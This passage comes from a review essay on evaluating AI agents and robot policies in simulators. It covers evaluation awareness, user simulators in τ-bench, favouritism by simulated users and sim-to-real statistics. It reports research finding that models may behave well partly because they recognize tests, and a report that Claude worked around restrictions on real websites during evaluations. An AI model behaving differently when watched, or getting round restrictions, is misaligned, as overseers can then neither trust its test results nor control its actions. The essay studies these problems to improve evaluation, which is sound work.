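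Some of this may come from how the records were chosen. Agent tasks made up 44% of the real records but only 24% of the tests, so simply labeling every chat a test and every agent task real would score about 0.60. It also mattered which model wrote a real record, since every judge found those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most convincing. These effects make the exact scores uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for a score of 0.89.

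A model may recognize a test when asked about it without having noticed it unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model afterward can't reveal whether it recognized the test while working. Researchers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may notice a test without writing that down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such remarks from most of the open-weight models it surveyed in staged agent scenarios.

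*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found a signal in the internal activity of each that distinguished tests from real use, with a best AUROC above 0.7. In the Olmo family, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the signal was present before any fine-tuning and grew when the models learned from example answers. The presence of this signal doesn't mean that a model acts on it.

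### Whether recognition changes conduct

To test whether a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, researchers can steer it by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from remarks about being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Its good conduct in the unaltered tests may therefore have depended partly on recognizing them as tests.

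In experiments on eight open-weight models, researchers inserted a sentence about being tested into the models' written reasoning, or removed one, and compared the answers on four question sets covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. The answers changed little overall, although a few models shifted noticeably on particular sets.

These findings are compatible because removing a sentence may leave the recognition in place, while steering can act on it directly. However, steering may also disturb other parts of the model's behaviour. The experiments on written reasoning used questions, so they are weak evidence about agents. Recognition seems able to change conduct, but it is unclear how often it does so in simulators.

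Evaluators can still make models less likely to recognize that they are being tested. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. The designer of an office simulator should therefore make sure the request makes sense before adding more emails and staff names. Removing instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated recognition, even in capable models.

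*EvalDetectBench* recommends publishing safety test results with a score for how well the agent recognizes that it is being tested. An evaluator could also run two versions of the same scenario, one more obviously a test than the other. If the agent behaves well only in the more obvious version, its good score there is poor evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

### Tests that reach the outside world

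A more realistic test can also do more damage, because if the environment is connected to the internet, an agent's mistakes can affect people outside the test. Kumar and colleagues built local imitations of websites for 77 of their 100 tasks. The other 23 needed the real internet, so the researchers watched the agents during those tasks and were ready to intervene.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

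Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think tests can become much more realistic without becoming much more dangerous. They suggest giving agents goals that are unlikely to cause harm, containing the environment, and not rewarding especially harmful actions. Containment can fail and leave outsiders exposed, so before the first episode an evaluator should check what the agent can reach, then monitor its connections throughout.

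Conduct tests can also miss serious problems. In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a configuration error that leaves no solution within the permitted limits. The exercise shows whether the agent stops or goes beyond those limits, though having no solution would be a flaw in a skill test.

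## Judging whether a simulator result holds outside the simulator

A company that wants an agent to handle customer requests needs to know what share of real requests the agent will resolve. A simulator measures the share of simulated requests it resolves. That figure is a good guide to the real one only if the same factors determine success in both settings.

The simulator may leave out something important, such as a customer who mistypes a booking code or a cloth that slips from a robot's gripper. A language model playing a person may not behave as a real person would. The agent may also succeed by exploiting a quirk of the simulator. Agreement between two tests doesn't rule out any of these problems. For instance, the close match between AgentVQA and *SpatialWorld* links question answering to performance in a simulator, but doesn't link either to performance on a real robot.

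### τ-bench with real people

τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues released in 2024, is the customer-service test in which a language model plays the customer of an airline or an online shop. Each task has a database, a set of company rules for the agent, and an instruction that only the customer sees, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. After the conversation, a program gives a reward of 1 if the database matches the expected final state and 0 if it doesn't.

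For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (March 2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer. The participants followed the same instructions and talked to the same agent, built on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations and showed how much one group of people differs from another. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks.

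The models were more polite, more talkative and more alike than the people. GPT-4o is typical.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Hedging, such as "maybe" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave details only when the agent asked for them, couldn't identify the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full, friendly sentences and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologized and asked for help finding the right one.

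The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. The 77.8% is partly luck because it is the highest of 31 results, but the agent did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with people. It did worse with four models specially trained to imitate users or play characters, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following the instructions. A simulated customer can therefore make a test too easy or too hard.

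Zhou, Sun and colleagues think the agent did better with simulated customers because they volunteered information and tolerated mistakes. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary these habits one at a time. Some human participants may also have failed tasks because they misread their instructions, although an automatic judge removed conversations in which participants played the role badly.

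A simulated user can produce realistic success rates without sounding human. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's communication style. But when the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. An evaluator who cares about success rates should therefore compare those rates directly instead of judging how natural the conversations sound.

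Telling a model to act more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on the same tasks, but its share of hedging messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. The average error in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

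### What the automatic reward missed

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same whichever reward the agent received.

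The reward may be right in some of these cases. A customer may be delighted to receive a refund that the rules forbid, while the database check correctly fails the agent. τ-bench also has faulty tasks, as Zhu and colleagues showed with the agent that scored 38% by doing nothing. The reward is clearly a poor measure of customer satisfaction, but the survey can't show how well the reward measures compliance with the rules.

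A language model's rating is not a good substitute for the customer's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three levels. A high pass^*k*, the chance of success in all *k* attempts, also doesn't show that a result holds outside the simulator, because an agent can be consistently good with one unrealistic simulated customer.

The people in the study talked to only one agent, so the study doesn't show whether tests with simulated customers rank agents correctly. If every agent gained 14 points, their order would stay the same. But an agent that is bad at asking questions might gain more than the others from customers who volunteer everything.

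### A simulated user that takes sides

A simulated user could also distort a ranking by favouring one agent. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether existing checks would detect this. They started from real sessions in which people and agents made things such as web apps and games. They planted one fault at a time in a simulated user and compared its scores with those of an unaltered one. The ten faults included changing the goal, stopping early and approving broken work. In the favouritism test, the simulated user excused a chosen agent's errors, accepted its imperfect work and gave it warmer feedback.

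Three existing sets of checks were compared on the ten faults. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six, and VISTA detected five. All three missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks, probably because a lenient simulated user looks normal in any one conversation. The bias appears only when someone compares how the user treats different agents. Even an unaltered simulated user showed similar leniency. It used the word "perfect" both for an agent that delivered the logo and banner files for a video channel and for one that delivered only prompts for making them.

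Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose checking the ranking itself. They rank agents by simulated users' reactions, then compare the result with a ranking from real users. Their measure is Kendall's τ, which has nothing to do with τ-bench:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders. They combine this with two checks of behaviour. One compares the habits of simulated and real users as groups, and the other checks whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents.

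The new checks detected all ten faults, but the researchers chose both the faults and the checks. The evidence on favouritism is also weaker than it appears. The researchers' ranking measure fell by 0.04 and SimulatorArena's by 0.03, but only the first fall was clearly distinguishable from chance. When a tenth of the sampled conversations were biased, the ranking check did little better than guessing.

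They also used the checks to compare six simulated users on 351 real sessions. The best ranking of nine agents had a τ of 0.67, meaning that 30 of the 36 pairs of agents were in the right order. The simulated user that produced it resembled real users less closely than another whose ranking had only 26 pairs in the right order. As with GPT-4o in τ-bench, the more lifelike simulated user was not better for evaluating agents. The reference ranking is also imperfect because it relied on a language model to interpret real users' reactions.

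### The same robots in simulation and in reality

Robotics researchers can test more directly whether a simulator result holds in the real world by running the same policy in a simulator and on a real robot. A policy here is a model that takes camera images, usually with a written instruction, and outputs movements.

Some simulators combine ordinary physics software with a 3D copy of a real scene. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds such copies from short videos. *DREAM* (2026) also reconstructs the robot's workspace, while *WorldComposer* (2026) generates scenes that resemble real ones. Other simulators are neural networks that generate the next camera images from the robot's actions. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) adapts Google's video model Veo for this purpose. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training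 and Evaluation* (2026) and *RoboWorld* (2026) describe other learned simulators.

Most of these studies report Pearson's *r*, which is 1 when simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. A constant gap between the two rates does not change *r*. Several studies also report the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy, an evaluator finds the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, takes the largest difference in real success rate among those pairs, and then averages these maximums over all policies.

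Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real trials but in 50%, 30% and 35% of simulated ones. The simulator reverses the order of the last two policies, whose real success rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 10 + 10)/3, or 6.7 points. The simulated rates are 25 points too low on average, but *r* is 0.84.

| Study | Compared | Order of policies | Absolute success in simulation |
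|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | six scenes | average *r* = 0.9, lowest 0.81 | – |
| *WorldComposer* | four policies, three tasks | kept, *r* = 0.91 | close to real |
| *DREAM* | three policies, two tasks | kept | 7–14 points too low, with one exception |
| Gemini Robotics Team | eight policies, five tasks | kept | too low |
| *Interactive World Simulator* | four tasks, 20 matched starts each | strong positive correlation | slightly too high |
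| *RoboWorld* | eight policies | close to a real-world leaderboard | – |

Rankings carried over well in these studies, but absolute rates usually did not. Some simulator scores were too high and others too low, so an evaluator can't correct a new simulator's score by subtracting a standard amount.

The correlations rest on few policies. Jain and colleagues name four, and with four policies in a single scene, an *r* of 0.9 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to nearly 1. Similar results in six scenes are much better evidence. Each policy also received brief extra training on simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, but too much training also made the correlation worse.

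Simulators can also rank policies in the wrong order. Jain and colleagues tested the learned simulator Ctrl-World, which often generated false content when the robot touched an object, and found an MMRV of 22 points. On Libero, a popular conventional simulator, nearly all their policies scored between 90% and 95%, although the same policies ranged from poor to very good on real robots. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some learned simulators ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order, when they generated images in only two processing steps to save time.

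Learned simulators also tend to show agents succeeding despite mistakes. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that several competition entries overestimated success because their videos looked plausible even after a poor action. The researchers' own simulator tracked real success rates more closely, but independent confirmation would be useful.

### Correcting a score with a few real trials

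Matched real trials are the most direct test of a simulator, but they take a lot of work. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) explains that researchers would have to recreate each scene's structure, textures and camera positions, and it reports this comparison for only one task. For conversations, Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain.

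A small sample can also correct the simulated score. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) use a method called prediction-powered inference. The evaluator picks some starting conditions at random, runs the policy from each one both in simulation and in reality, and runs many more trials in simulation alone. The estimate of real success is

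(average of the *N* extra simulated runs) + (average of real minus simulated result over the *n* pairs)

Suppose a policy is tested in 50 pairs of trials, each with one simulated run and one real run, and succeeds 36 times in simulation and 30 times in reality. It also succeeds in 70% of 1,000 extra simulated runs. Subtracting the 12-point gap between the paired results from 70% gives an estimated real success rate of 58%. If the two results differ in ten pairs, with eight successes only in simulation and two only in reality, the 95% interval extends about 12 points either way. The 50 real trials alone would give about 14 points, so the simulated runs narrow the interval only slightly.

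Now suppose the simulated and real results differ in only two pairs, both successes in simulation and failures in reality. The estimate becomes 66%, and the interval shrinks to about six points either way. The method works well when the simulator predicts the results of individual trials. A simulator may not do this even if policies' average results in simulation correlate highly with their real averages. If simulated and real results were unrelated from trial to trial, the correction would make the interval wider than one computed from the real trials alone.

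Running more simulations reduces only random error. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that using 200 simulated starts narrowed the uncertainty intervals and made the correlation with real-world results more stable. But if a simulator consistently overstates a policy's success rate, more runs will only estimate that inflated rate more precisely.

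### Whether failures match

A policy can have the same success rate in a simulator as in reality but fail for different reasons. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined this in seven learned simulators. For their main results, they used a conventional simulator in place of reality, which let them run five policies 50 times on each of 20 tasks.

The best learned simulator had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference on success rates, but only 0.052 on the stage at which policies failed. Rerunning the reference gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903, so chance doesn't explain the drop. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, a policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of reference episodes and failed while placing a block in 16%. In one learned simulator, these figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who trusted that simulator would have worked on placing blocks,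 even though the policy failed more often at grasping the small one.

The researchers also looked for small changes that make a policy fail. When they turned a bottle by another 20 degrees, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Only two of the seven learned simulators predicted any fall, and both predicted a fall of just 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes, the simulators underestimated the size of the effect in 95.2% of comparisons. The researchers chose changes with large effects, so this figure doesn't describe ordinary scenes, but a safety test most needs accurate predictions for changes like these.

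Simulators that predict text also need to be checked over whole episodes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models have reached about 99% accuracy on single steps in structured text environments such as ALFWorld. Small errors still accumulate, as they do for agents. If the errors were independent, only about 60% of 50-step episodes would be error-free.

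### Agents that fit the simulator too well

A simulator that passes these tests may still give misleading results for the next agent. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a learned simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. The risk is greatest when developers train an agent inside the simulator, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the score. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends searching for such exploits, including false contacts between objects and episodes that end too early.

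Picking the best of many policies by simulated score overstates how good the winner is, just as picking the best of many protocols does. If 100 policies are equally good and the simulator's error has a standard deviation of five points, the winner will look about 12 points better than it is. After choosing or training an agent in a simulator, an evaluator should therefore run new matched trials with that agent, because the trials that validated the simulator on earlier agents don't cover it.

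### Ranking, success rates and safety

A claim that one agent is better than another needs the least evidence, because any error that affects both equally cancels out. The evaluator still has to show that the simulator ranks several agents correctly, including some whose performance is similar. In the Veo tests, all the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made them hard to tell apart.

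Estimating how often an agent will succeed requires matched real trials drawn from the conditions in which the agent will work, because one can't rely on errors cancelling out. Results with airline customers in the United States, for example, would not establish a success rate for patients or for customers elsewhere.

Safety claims need the strongest evidence because they often concern rare events. After 300 harmless real trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of harm is still about 1%. A simulator can easily run 30,000 harmless episodes, which would lower that limit to about 1 in 10,000, but only for harm that the simulator can produce. An evaluator can test whether the simulator reproduces known real failures. Even if it reproduced 20 out of 20, it could still miss up to 14% of failures of the same kind, and the evaluator would not know whether it can produce kinds of failure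 that nobody has seen yet.

Finding a hazard takes much less evidence than ruling one out. The Gemini Robotics Team edited safety risks into pictures of a robot's workspace and ran a policy in the simulated scenes. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. The team then recreated both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.
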